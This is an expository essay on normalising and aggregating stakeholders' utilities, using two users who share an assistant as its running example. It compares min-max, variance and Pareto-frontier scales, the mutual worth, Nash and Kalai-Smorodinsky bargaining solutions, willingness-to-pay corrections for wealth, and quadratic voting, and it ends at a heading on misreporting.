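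One could object that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps its scale should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say shows how they really compare. But they think it can guide a decision-maker who wants to stop extreme theories from dominating, or who needs a common scale where no true comparison exists. The objection is weaker when the parties are people, like Ana and Ben.

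They make "equal say" precise in two ways. In the first, every party begins with the same value for every option, which gives it no influence at all. It also has a fixed amount of credit, which it spends by moving its values apart. Two parties have equal say if their values are equally far from the nearest flat set of values. In Ana's case, the nearest flat set in straight-line distance gives every policy her mean of 4.75, and the distance is

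√(5.25² + 2.75² + 2.25² + 4.75²) = 7.92

For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. Other ways of measuring distance give other scales.

| Measure of distance | Ana | Ben | Resulting scale | Ben's multiplier | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all the gaps | 15 | 10 | Average distance from the median | 1.50 | B |
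| Straight line | 7.92 | 7.14 | Variance | 1.11 | C |
| Largest gap | 5 | 5 | Min-max | 1.00 | C |

MacAskill and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure. Its main attraction is that it treats all directions in the space of possible values alike. For Ana and Ben, whether B or C wins depends on the measure used.

The second version uses voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election when every combination of the other votes is equally likely. Suppose a party gets a tiny amount of extra weight and knows nothing about what the others want. The extra weight changes the choice between two options only if the others are almost evenly balanced between them. The bigger the gap between the two options on the party's own scale, the less balanced the others have to be, so the chance of changing the choice is proportional to that gap. Averaged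 over pairs of options, the chance is proportional to the party's mean difference. Giving every party the same chance of changing the choice therefore leads to the mean difference method.

A party also cares how much it gains when it is decisive. That gain is the same gap, so the expected benefit of extra weight depends on the gap squared. Giving every party the same expected benefit leads to variance scaling. This comes close to the willingness-to-pay reading of variance that Armstrong couldn't find, since the expected benefit is what a party would pay for a little more influence. But doubling a party's numbers doubles both its chance of being decisive and its gain, which quadruples the price. The price therefore depends on the scale already in use and can't be worked out from the party's preferences alone.

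The proof also assumes that each option appears on a menu independently of the others. This is a strong assumption, because real menus often contain several versions of the same proposal. MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only scale that both versions support under the assumptions they consider most natural. But the first version supports min-max under a different measure of distance, and the second supports the mean difference method if the size of the gain is ignored.

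Variance also has a practical advantage in that a designer can estimate it from a random sample. A reader of Armstrong's comparison pointed out that searching all possible policies for the best and worst is often infeasible, and that an adversary could exploit the search.

### Scaling one decision at a time

A designer can apply any of these scales to each decision separately or fix it once for all the decisions the parties might face. MacAskill and colleagues call these narrow and broad scaling, and show that narrow scaling can go round in a circle. Their example has three parties and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

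| Party | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow scale makes the gap between them the same size for every party, so the decision becomes a weighted majority vote. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. A system that used narrow scaling would replace X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X again.

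Broad scaling avoids the circle. If the designer sets each party's range over all three options to 1, X scores 0.45, Y 0.50 and Z 0.55, and this order holds whichever two options are available. Broad scaling also allows a decision to matter more to one party than to another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and narrow min-max scaling removes this difference.

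The drawback of a broad scale is that it requires some idea of how an option compares with everything the parties might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which is a separate question from how to find that choice in practice. Someone building an assistant also needs a procedure they can use.

### Outcomes that nobody would choose

Adding options makes another problem with min-max worse. Suppose the assistant could also adopt policy E, which deletes Ana's files and is worth −30 to her and 0 to Ben. Nobody would choose E, since A is just as good for Ben and far better for Ana. But because E is so bad for Ana, it stretches her range from 10 to 40, and each of her points now counts a quarter as much as before. B scores 1.05 and C scores 0.78, so B wins.

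Arrow called the 0-to-1 sum "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024, *Quantifying Inefficiency*). A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly objected that far-fetched possibilities would determine the system's behaviour, and suggested giving a dollar the same value for every party instead. Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar reflects only small changes near the present situation, whereas min-max accounts for everything at stake. He added that min-max uses the expected utility of each policy, so an unlikely disaster has little effect. If E carried only a 1% chance of the −30 outcome and were otherwise worth 0 to Ana, her range would be 10.3. This reply doesn't help if a policy would certainly cause the disaster.

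Gonczarowski and Segev's more direct solution is to measure each party's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and gambles from which no party can gain without another losing. Ana's values on the frontier run from 2 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 10, so Ben's multiplier is 0.8 and C wins. Adding E changes nothing because E isn't on the frontier.

Gonczarowski and Segev derive this scale from six axioms. Under one axiom, removing options must not change the differences between the scores of the remaining options, as long as each party's best and worst outcomes on the frontier stay the same. If the axiom refers to the worst outcome overall instead, the result is the ordinary min-max sum. The choice between the two scales therefore depends on which worst outcome should be the reference point. Gonczarowski and Segev don't claim that their axioms are the only reasonable ones.

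The frontier can still include extreme options. Suppose policy F is worth −30 to Ana and 10.1 to Ben. F is narrowly Ben's favourite, so it is on the frontier, and it widens Ana's range to 40. B then beats C by 1.04 to 0.77, while F scores only 0.25. The random dictator scale has the same weakness, because Ben would pick F if he won the draw.

### Will the parties regret the scale later?

Suppose the designer fixes the min-max scale while E is still possible, and engineers later rule E out. B wins if the scale stays the same, but C wins if the designer recalculates it. Ana would regret agreeing to the original scale, and Ben would not want to change it.

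Armstrong intended designers to normalise once, at a particular time, and accepted that the result would be inconsistent over time. One reader objected that if people will almost certainly regret fixing a scale, something is probably wrong with the idea. Armstrong answered that any scale based on expected future differences has this feature. In his example, one goal depends almost entirely on what happens within a day, and another succeeds only if a person performs the same action every day for ten years. The two goals count about equally if they are scaled today, but if they were scaled in two days, the tiny part of the first goal that is still undecided would count as much as the entire ten-year project.

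A designer could choose an idealised starting point, before anyone had learned anything, as MacAskill and colleagues do with their prior beliefs. Armstrong considers this just another choice of time. He also says that regret has an unusual meaning here, because it concerns the weights on preferences that one agent holds. That reply is reasonable for a single agent unsure of its values, but it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, since one would lose what the other gained.

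MacAskill and colleagues point out that recomputing the scale after every discovery has its own drawback, because a person could then choose an option knowing that afterwards she would wish she had chosen another.

The reader who raised the objection preferred to keep options open, and to treat normalisation as a second-best method for when time or competition forces a decision. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested keeping them open by giving each set of values a share of the resources now and leaving most of the negotiation until people understand the problem better. This works for money or computing time, which the parties can divide. But Ana and Ben share one assistant that has to adopt one policy, so they would still need an interim rule for choosing it.

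## What changes when there is a status quo and some parties are stronger than others?

The scales in the last two sections treat the status quo, D, as one more policy to choose from. But Ana and Ben can each refuse a proposal and fall back on D. Min-max picks C, which would take Ana from 0 to 7 but leave Ben at 6, so he would gain nothing by agreeing to it.

Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, also objects that such scales ignore power. He imagines a negotiation between a slug that owns at most one leaf and the New Republic, the government from *Star Wars*, which commands a galaxy's fleets and factories. If a rule compares their utilities without regard to power, a sizeable share of the galaxy's production goes to satisfying the slug. The Republic would never accept this. Armstrong doubts that it would be fair either, because the Republic already combines the preferences of countless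 individuals, yet the rule would give it no more weight than one slug.

### Full control as the unit

On Armstrong's account, what a party really offers in a trade is influence over its own decisions. He therefore measures each party's gains against what it would gain from controlling everybody's decisions:

scaled gain = (u(option) − u(default)) / (u(full control) − u(default))

The default point is worth 0 to every party and full control is worth 1. The option with the highest sum of scaled gains wins. Armstrong calls this the Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution, because each party's unit depends on how much the other's decisions are worth to it.

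Suppose the Republic has a billion leaves, the slug has one, and each values every extra leaf equally. With full control, the Republic would gain one leaf and the slug would gain a billion. The rule divides each party's utility by that potential gain, so a leaf counts a billion times as much if it goes to the Republic. Giving more weight to the party with less to gain roughly tracks bargaining power, since a strong party already has most of what it wants and a weak party has little to offer it.

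For Ana and Ben, full control means A and B respectively. Ana could gain 10 over D, and Ben could gain 4.

| Policy | Ana's gain over D | Ben's gain over D | Ana's gain ÷ 10 | Ben's gain ÷ 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

B wins, whereas C won under min-max. Each of Ben's points now counts 2.5 times as much as one of Ana's, well above the 1.25 at which B overtakes C. His points count for more because the status quo, D, is already worth 6 to him. If it were worth 0, he could gain 10, and C would win by 1.3 to 1.2. Whoever chooses the default point therefore has some control over the outcome.

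Nobody would choose policy E, which deletes Ana's files. Including it affects min-max but not this scale, because it changes neither the default point nor anyone's favourite policy.

### Power or contentment?

Ben's large weight might mean that he controls more than Ana does, or only that the status quo suits him. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. One reader of *Gains from trade* illustrated this with a different slug, which cares about its own leaf and hardly anything else. It would only slightly prefer a galaxy full of leaves, so full control is worth very little to it. The rule therefore multiplies its utility by a large number. If the slug is more self-centred than the Republic, its preferences get the greater weight, even though it has no more power than before.

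Armstrong answered that neither of two parties can lose more than it could have gained, so a party that can gain little can also lose little. On this scale, the default point has a sum of 0, so the winning option's sum is at least 0. Since neither party's scaled gain can exceed 1, neither can fall below −1. The limit is looser in larger groups. With ten parties, nine could each gain up to 1, so the tenth could lose up to nine times its greatest possible gain.

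The same reader worried that parties would find it useful to stop caring about things they didn't expect to influence. Parties could also lie about what they want, and Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that fixing a default point doesn't prevent this.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The two best-known bargaining solutions also start from a default point. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, among those that leave nobody below the default. Suppose the assistant has to adopt one of the four policies outright. A is excluded because Ben would lose 6. The product is 2 × 4 = 8 for B and 0 for C and D, so the solution is B. If the assistant may also use lotteries, it can raise the product to 9.8 with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, which gives Ana an expected gain of 3.5 and Ben one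 of 2.8.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution looks for the largest equal shares of the parties' greatest possible gains:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

Here d is a party's utility at the default point and m is the most it could get. Of the four policies, only D gives equal shares, and both are zero. A common-sense version for such cases picks the policy whose smaller share is largest, which is B, with shares of 0.2 and 1. If lotteries are allowed, a 47% chance of B and a 53% chance of C gives each party about 47% of its greatest possible gain.

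| Rule | Without lotteries | With lotteries | Ana's gain with lotteries | Ben's gain with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual worth | B | B | 2 | 4 |
| Nash | B | 70% B, 30% C | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | B | 47% B, 53% C | 4.67 | 1.87 |

Lotteries make no difference to mutual worth, because a lottery's sum is an average of its outcomes' sums and can't exceed the best of them. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions choose B when only the four policies are available, but choose a mixture once lotteries are allowed. This switch conflicts with the expected utility axioms, which *Rational Bargaining* gives as a reason to prefer adding.

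Many people would still think it fairer to flip a coin between two equal claimants than to give one of them everything. *Rational Bargaining* offers three explanations: people may value being treated alike in public, a coin is a sensible way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. A secret coin flip by an unbiased arbitrator has none of these advantages, and according to the paper there is no other reason to prefer it. The paper also notes that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one side in over 94.5% of its cases.

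Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, prefers the Nash solution. He studies whether civilisations that can't communicate might still cooperate because they reason alike, so he wants a rule that many of them would find independently. The Nash solution follows from a few axioms. Nobody ends up below the default, no party could do better without another doing worse, the units of utility don't matter, the parties' names don't matter, and removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the result. The Nash solution also emerges from a simple model of bargaining in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejection carries a small risk that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution.

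The argument for Kalai-Smorodinsky is that a party should not end up worse off when its best possible outcome improves and all else stays equal. The Nash solution can violate this. Treutlein isn't persuaded, partly because of how Kalai-Smorodinsky treats two parties who share a goal. Suppose three people are dividing a gain of 1, and whatever either of the first two gets benefits both of them equally. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives half to the shared goal and half to the third person, as if the first two were one person. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds. Mutual worth gives it everything, because each unit spent on it counts twice in the sum.

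Armstrong objects that a product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense at all" and that an expected utility maximiser would use a sum. Treutlein replies that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also maximise a sum, with suitable weights. In the example, both mixtures of B and C maximise Ana's utility plus 1.25 times Ben's, since B and C tie at that weight. Using a sum therefore doesn't settle the matter, because Armstrong still has to explain why the weights should come from full control.

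### What a party can expect before it knows whom it will meet

Armstrong's explanation concerns a party that doesn't yet know whom it will deal with. He assumes it is as likely to face any situation as its mirror image, in which the two sides have swapped places. In a situation like Ana and Ben's, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives the party a scaled gain of 0.47 whichever side it is on. Mutual worth gives it 0.2 on one side and 1 on the other, or 0.6 on average. In general, if Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each side h and mutual worth gives them x and y, then x + y is at least 2h, because mutual worth maximises the sum of the scaled gains and the equal split was one of the available outcomes.

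He uses the same reasoning to justify deals in which someone loses. Suppose the best available outcome gives one side ½ and the other −¼. A party equally likely to be on either side expects to gain ⅛ if it accepts such deals and 0 if it insists on never losing.

Armstrong also expected losses to be rare, because with many possible outcomes, the one with the highest sum will probably benefit both sides. If the sum exceeds 1, as it does for B, neither side can lose. One reader doubted that sums this high were common, since good deals are harder to find than bad ones. Another said that people probably interact most often by passing strangers in the street, where neither person hands over a wallet although each would gain from controlling the other. Armstrong replied that the weights are meant to cover all future dealings between two parties, and that a large part of the world economy depends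 on trade.

The assumption of mirror images is harder to defend, because parties usually know roughly how strong they are compared with the people they are likely to meet. Wei Dai, a reader of the post, described someone who is equally likely to meet a slightly richer person or a nearly penniless one. Suppose she has $1,000, the others have $1,100 and $10, and everyone values each dollar equally. The richer party in each pair takes everything, as the next part explains, so she ends up with either nothing or $1,010. Her average is $505, about half of what she started with. Armstrong agreed that she should prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He had assumed that a party knows nothing about the other's abilities and values, and said that a party that knows more can choose the rule that suits it.

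Another objection is that a scaled gain of 1 can represent different amounts, such as one leaf to a party in the Republic's position and a billion leaves to one in the slug's. Averaging the scaled gains treats the two as equal, which might make a strong party too optimistic about its prospects. Armstrong thought a party could meet both a situation and its mirror image with the same stakes, but accepted that a proper answer needs explicit probabilities for the parties it might meet.

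Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, supplies such probabilities for a closely related rule, which adds scaled gains but allows only outcomes that leave nobody below the status quo. He imagines a person who expects an endless series of negotiations and is equally likely to take each role in them, such as landlord or tenant, or employer or employee. Among rules that ignore the arbitrary units of utility, this one gives her the highest expected utility. But the proof assumes that the size of the stakes is independent of the rest of the problem and has the same average in every role, and the objection is to these assumptions. Most people also don't have an equal chance of each role, since they are much more likely to be tenants than landlords all their lives, or the reverse.

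Treutlein points out that the Nash solution can also account for uncertainty. If the parties apply it to their expected utilities before they learn their roles, the result is efficient given their beliefs at that point. He thinks that even a party with very little information has some view of whether a deal will benefit it, and that a rational party will stay out if it expects not to benefit.

### Everything to the richer party

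The example of two people with $1,000 and $1,100 comes from the same discussion. Suppose both value every dollar equally and can only give money to each other. The poorer person could gain at most $1,100 and the richer one at most $1,000. A dollar therefore adds 1/1,100 to the sum if the poorer person has it and 1/1,000 if the richer one does. The sum is highest when the richer person has all $2,100. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would leave both people as they were, because neither can gain unless the other loses.

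A small change in wealth can reverse the result. Suppose that before the negotiation someone offers to give the richer person $50 and the poorer one $250. If the richer person accepts, she has $1,150 and the other has $1,250, so the other gets all $2,400. She should therefore refuse the offer, even though it would give both of them more money before the negotiation. The reader who raised this problem suggested fixing the default point before any such offer arrives.

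Armstrong accepted these calculations. If both utilities are linear, he explained, the possible divisions form a straight line, and any rule that maximises a sum will almost always choose one end of it. He didn't see this as a fault in itself, because a party that cares about expected utility has no reason to prefer the middle of the line to an equal chance of either end. He also thought that linear utilities were unusual, and gave a case in which the poorer person gets everything:

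| Outcome | Poorer person's scaled gain | Richer person's scaled gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer person has $2,100 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both keep what they have | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Richer person has $2,100 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In this case the richer person minds losing $1,100 only half as much as he would enjoy gaining $1,000. That is odd for money, since most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The example still shows that wealth alone doesn't determine the winner.

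Dai's other counterexample uses more ordinary preferences. A woman and a man each own one unit of a resource. She values every unit equally. He values the resource as much as she does until he has 1 unit, then only a ninth as much until he has 1.9 units, and after that he wants no more. Full control would bring him another 0.9 units worth a ninth each, a gain of 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utility by 10. Each extra unit between 1 and 1.9 then counts as 10/9 for him and only 1 for her. He ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units, and she loses nine tenths of her unit to him even though he values that portion only a ninth as much as she does.

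A commenter in the thread attributed this to his low best possible outcome and said diminishing returns matter only because they make that outcome low. If her utility jumped to 2 at 1.05 units and stayed there, she would get 1.05 units and he would keep 0.95. The commenter is right, but people's desire for most goods does fall as they get more of them, so cases like Dai's are probably common. Someone who is nearly satisfied gets a large weight and can use it to take things from people who need them more.

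### Allowing only mutual gains

Armstrong offered his critics a variant that excludes any option that leaves someone below the default. It chooses B for Ana and Ben, with the same score of 1.2. In the money example both people keep what they have, and in Dai's example each keeps one unit. Pivato and *Rational Bargaining* use nearly the same rule, but they also exclude those options when measuring each party's greatest possible gain. Ana's greatest gain is then 7 instead of 10, because A would harm Ben and is excluded, and B scores 1.29 to C's 1.

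Treutlein requires every party to gain from a compromise and rejects the original rule because it doesn't guarantee this. The variant guarantees only that nobody loses, and it can still divide the gains very unevenly. One reader imagined a man and a woman who can find a large haul of treasure together. Alone, he could find a third of it and she could find nothing. The variant counts each person's largest possible gain from cooperating as 1. His is two thirds of the haul, so the whole haul is worth 1.5 on his scale and 1 on hers. She gets an item only if its share of the haul's total value is at least 1.5 times as large for her as for him. If their tastes are similar, he gets everything, although two thirds of the haul depended on her help. If they both valued the treasure in proportion to its price, the Nash solution would give her a third of it.

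Armstrong didn't find this especially unfair to her. If her partner could find very little alone, their scales would be almost the same and she would get the items she likes more than he does. If he could find most of the haul alone, she contributes little. But if their tastes are identical, she gets nothing even if he could find only 1% of the haul alone.

A guarantee against falling below the default is also worth little if the other party can make the default worse. Armstrong wanted the default point to separate offers, which improve on the status quo, from threats, which worsen it. The default point is clear enough in simple trades, where each side can keep the goods it brought, but he didn't say how to find it in harder cases.

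Suppose two people who value each dollar equally are dividing $1, and one threatens to destroy $20 of the other's savings if they don't agree. If the default point includes the threatened loss, the victim gains at least $20 from any agreement. The Nash solution and mutual worth, with or without the restriction to mutual gains, both give the whole dollar to the person making the threat. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives that person about 95 cents. If the default point leaves out the threatened loss, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each person 50 cents, and mutual worth rates every division equally.

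## What changes when the payment is in money?

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, the parties pay in utility, which has no natural unit. Money has one, so a designer could instead ask Ana and Ben how many dollars each policy is worth to them and add up the answers. Suppose a point on Ana's original scale is worth $100 to her and a point on Ben's is worth $20 to him.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Total |
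|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| B | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| C | $700 | $120 | $820 |
| D (status quo) | $0 | $120 | $120 |

Ana's favourite, A, now wins because Ben's points count a fifth as much as hers. C would overtake A only if Ben's points counted at least half as much as Ana's.

### Giving a dollar the same value for everyone

The commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* who objected to far-fetched possibilities proposed the same unit for moral theories. The rule divides each party's utility function by the value that party gets from one more dollar:

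û = u / (value of one more dollar)

Armstrong complained that this method considers only small changes, and the commenter gave two replies. The first was that most real decisions concern small changes, so it isn't crazy to base a scale on them. The second was that small changes carry some information about large ones. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the value of the next dollar limits how much a large sum can be worth. Someone who valued a large sum disproportionately could bet a dollar on a small chance of winning it, which would make that dollar more valuable too.

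The rule works badly for theories that place little value on money. If a dollar is worth a thousandth as much to one theory as to another, on their original scales, the rule multiplies the first theory's numbers by a factor a thousand times larger. The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the decision-maker owns, and hoped that resources wouldn't go to a theory that gains nothing from them. But even if a theory that forbids lying received no money, its large weight could still block every lie.

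The commenter later found a mistake in the proposal. Giving a theory more resources increases its weight, though it had seemed that this would reduce it. Suppose a person divides $100 between two theories, with 60% credence in the first and 40% in the second, and each theory values money by the logarithm of what she spends on it. She starts with $50 for each. An extra dollar is then worth the same to both, so after weighting by credence the best split is $60 and $40. With that split, an extra dollar is worth less to the first theory than to the second, so recalculating the scale raises the first theory's weight, and the split becomes about $69 and $31. Each round multiplies the ratio between the shares by 1.5, and after ten rounds the second theory has less than $2.

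She could stop this by fixing the scale once, but she would then face the regret that Armstrong's readers complained about. If her credences were equal, the rule would preserve whatever split she started with. The commenter still thought the dollar scale was sane for value learning, in which an AI system tries to work out what someone wants, but not for moral uncertainty.

### Does Ana care more, or is she richer?

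We can't tell from Ana's higher dollar figures whether she cares five times as much about the assistant's policy as Ben does, or has so much money that giving up $100 matters no more to her than giving up $20 does to him.

Economists who study cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for a public policy, have argued about this for decades. Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay*, a law review essay from 2021, defines the most that a person with wealth ω would pay for a benefit as the amount m that solves

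v(ω) − v(ω − m) = Δu

where v is the utility the person gets from wealth and Δu is the utility of the benefit. The left side is what the person sacrifices by paying. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a rich person sacrifices less with each dollar, so m rises with wealth even when Δu stays the same. If v is a logarithm, two people who get the same small benefit would give up the same percentage of their wealth. At 1%, someone with $280,000 would pay $2,800 and someone with $19,000 would pay $190.

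Those are roughly the 70th and 30th percentiles of wealth in the 2016 American data that Bar-Gill uses. With that gap, a policy for the richer person can win even if the alternative would give the poorer person 14 times as much utility. For policies with very large effects, the multiple reaches 200, partly because nobody can pay more than they own. Between the 60th and 40th percentiles, it ranges from about 3.4 to 17.

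On a logarithmic scale, a dollar counts in inverse proportion to its owner's wealth, so the correction is simple for small benefits. The next table divides Ana's dollars by the ratio of her wealth to Ben's.

| Ana's wealth relative to Ben's | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 400 | 820 | 120 | A |
| 3.4 times (60th and 40th percentiles) | 294 | 259 | 326 | 120 | C |
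| 14.7 times (70th and 30th percentiles) | 68 | 214 | 168 | 120 | B |

Three different policies can come out best with the same reported prices. The correction also assumes, as Bar-Gill acknowledges, that everyone gets the same utility from the same wealth. That assumption compares utility between people, and avoiding such comparisons was much of the appeal of using money. The correction would be wrong for Ana if she were no richer than Ben but cared less about money.

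Governments often use one average price for everyone instead, as most American agencies do for reductions in the risk of death. If one policy saves 1,000 lives among the rich and another saves 2,000 among the poor, the first might be worth more at individual prices, but the second is worth more at an average price. Bar-Gill points out that this works only for a benefit that everyone wants about equally. Ana and Ben want different things from the assistant, so there is no shared benefit to average over.

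### Can compensation or taxes correct for wealth?

The traditional defence of dollar totals is that the winners could compensate the losers. In the version named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, a change passes the test if the winners would pay more for it than the losers would accept in compensation. Moving from C to A is worth $300 to Ana and costs Ben $120, so it passes. This assumes Ben would accept the same amount to give something up as he would pay to get it, which is often false of real people.

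The defence is strong if Ana pays. Suppose the assistant adopts A and she gives Ben $250. She is then $750 better off than under her worst policy, and he is $250 better off than under his. Without a payment, the corresponding gains would be $700 and $120 under C, and $200 each under B. Both therefore prefer A with the payment to B or C without one, whatever the reason for Ana's higher prices. If she doesn't pay, Ben gets his worst policy on the grounds that she could have afforded to compensate him.

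Real payments also change what a low willingness to pay means. Bar-Gill considers a rule that makes a product safer and more expensive. If poor buyers would rather spend the money on rent, their low willingness to pay is a good reason not to impose the rule on them. Using an average willingness to pay would harm these buyers. With the wealth gap between the 70th and 30th percentiles, it could force the poorer person to pay up to 9.38 times what the safety feature is worth to him. Individual willingness to pay is therefore much more informative when the people affected bear the cost than when somebody else does, which is the case when an assistant asks for dollar values but collects nothing.

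A government can also choose policies by dollar totals and use taxes to redistribute the gains. This may work reasonably well for a country, where one tax system can offset thousands of decisions, although taxes have their own costs. The operator of an assistant usually can't tax Ana. Without redistribution, the unfairness can accumulate. Bar-Gill notes that policies chosen by willingness to pay may make the rich richer. They would then pay more for the next policy, which would make prices a worse guide to utility.

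### When value is not linear in money

The dollar table counts each of Ana's points as $100, from the first to the tenth. This is a reasonable approximation if she has plenty of money. But suppose she has only $500 and values it logarithmically. She would pay $100, a fifth of her money, for the first point, and a fifth of whatever is left for each further point. The ten points of A are now worth $446 to her instead of $1,000, and the seven points of C are worth $395. If Ben's figures stay the same, C wins by $515 to $446, even though Ana's preferences over the policies, and over gambles between them, have not changed.

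Averaging her dollar values also gives the wrong value for a gamble. An even chance of A or D is worth 5 points to her, and she would pay $336 for it, but the average of her prices for A and D is only $223. Canning (2023), in *Conducting Cost Benefit Analysis in Expected Utility Units Using Revealed Social Preferences*, objects to money values in general because they rely on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to a person in every situation, and so leave out the attitudes to risk that a utility function is supposed to record.

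The problem is worst when lives are at stake. Canning imagines a policy that would save 100 million people from death but kill one other person. The 100 million can offer no more than they own, and there may be no sum large enough to make the one person accept certain death. If so, Kaldor's test would reject the policy. John Hicks's related test compares what the one person would pay to prevent the policy with what the 100 million would need to be paid to give it up, and it would approve the policy.

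Canning instead proposes measuring benefits by the risk of death a person would accept to get them. Each person's own death counts as 0 and the status quo as 1, so the switch from death to the status quo has the same value for everyone. Canning's reason is that American agencies value all lives equally when they decide how much to spend on safety, so a consistent government should use the weights this implies. People may find it hard to state such risks for small benefits. An analyst can collect dollar prices for these and divide each by what the person would pay, per unit of risk, to avoid a small risk of death.

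Americans in the highest income quartile would pay about six times as much as those in the lowest to avoid the same small risk. If Ana is in the highest quartile and Ben in the lowest, each of her dollars counts a sixth as much as his, and C beats B by 237 to 233. The result is close, and it depends on a political decision about how to weight their dollars. British policy puts equal value on years of healthy life, which gives different weights.

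Anand (2000), in *Decisions vs. Willingness-to-Pay in Social Choice*, would also rather convert money into utility than the reverse, but doubts that people already have most of the prices analysts ask for. People often form a preference only when they need one, so if the assistant asks Ana for a dollar figure on an unfamiliar policy, she may make one up on the spot. Anand adds that rights, promises and fair procedure should also count in a public decision, and a price measures none of them directly. Any scale built from preferences has this omission, but it is probably easier to miss when the scale is in dollars.

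### Equal budgets and quadratic voting

The main remedy for wealth effects is to stop using real money. The operator could give Ana and Ben 100 credits each that buy only influence over the assistant, so that Ana's savings no longer matter. The operator must still decide how many votes a credit buys. If each credit bought one vote, Ana would do best to put all 100 on A, because she values A most. Ben would put all of his on B. A and B would tie, and C would get nothing, although it has the highest total on their original scales.

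Quadratic voting makes each additional vote more expensive:

cost = (number of votes)²

One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and the tenth vote alone costs 19. If each vote is worth b credits to a voter, she keeps buying until the next one costs about b. The next vote costs roughly twice the number she already has, so she stops at about b/2 votes. Someone with twice as much at stake therefore buys twice as many votes.

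Suppose Ana and Ben can buy whole or fractional votes for or against each policy, and each thinks every pair of policies is equally likely to be in a close contest. The best use of 100 credits is then to buy votes in proportion to how far the value a person places on each policy is above or below their average for all the policies.

| Policy | Ana's votes | Ben's votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
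| A | 6.63 | −7.70 | −1.07 |
| B | −3.47 | 6.30 | 2.83 |
| C | 2.84 | 0.70 | 3.54 |
| D | −6.00 | 0.70 | −5.30 |

Ana spends 44 credits on her votes for A and 36 on her votes against D. C wins. The squares of each person's votes add up to 100, so Ana's and Ben's equal budgets give their votes equal variances. Used this way, quadratic voting is another form of variance scaling, and adding copies of a policy would affect it in the same way.

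The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl analysed a version in which voters pay in real money. That version brings the wealth problem back. If Ana and Ben could each spend as much as they liked, they would buy votes in proportion to their dollar values, and A would win as it did in the first table. Under the quadratic price, twice the votes cost four times the money, which limits the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it.

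Equal budgets remove both possible reasons for Ana's higher figures, so if she does care five times as much as Ben, a single vote with 100 credits each will not show it. A budget that covers several decisions can recover some of this information. Suppose the credits must also cover votes on a second question, which matters three times as much to Ben as the choice of policy and not at all to Ana. He would spend 90 credits on the second question and 10 on the first. His votes on the four policies would shrink to about a third of their former size, and A would win. How Ben divides his credits shows which decisions matter most to him, but his concerns as a whole still count as much as Ana's.

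### Dividing the resources instead of the weights

Equal budgets suit people, who have an obvious claim to equal shares. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can give the theories unequal budgets. In the philosopher Harry Lloyd's property-rights approach to moral uncertainty, she divides her resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each. The shares can then change through trades that each theory would recommend.

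Suppose she has $1,000 to give away, with 60% credence in a theory that favours poverty relief and 40% in one that favours animal welfare. She assigns $600 to the first and $400 to the second. She can do this without knowing how a unit of value in one theory compares with a unit in the other. If what she eats matters a great deal under the animal welfare theory and hardly at all under the other, she might become a vegetarian and move $50 from animal charities to poverty relief, which would be an improvement under both theories.

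The two faults of the dollar scale largely disappear. A theory that places little value on money gets only the share its credence justifies, and some of that share can be traded for, say, a promise not to lie. The runaway split doesn't arise either, because her credences, not her current spending, determine the shares.

This is harder to apply to a single policy that two people have to share, since half of A and half of B may not be a possible policy. They could still trade something else, such as the assistant's working time. Suppose Ana and Ben each own 50 hours of it a month, and policy C is in force. A point is worth 2 hours to Ana and 4 hours to Ben. He would give up to 16 hours to replace C with B, and she would accept anything over 10, so they can agree on B. With only two traders, there is no market price to fix the amount between 10 and 16, so they again have to choose a bargaining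 rule. Ben may also be offering more hours per point only because he has less use for the assistant's time, and equal endowments don't correct for that.

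## Can a stakeholder gain by misreporting when nothing is actually paid?

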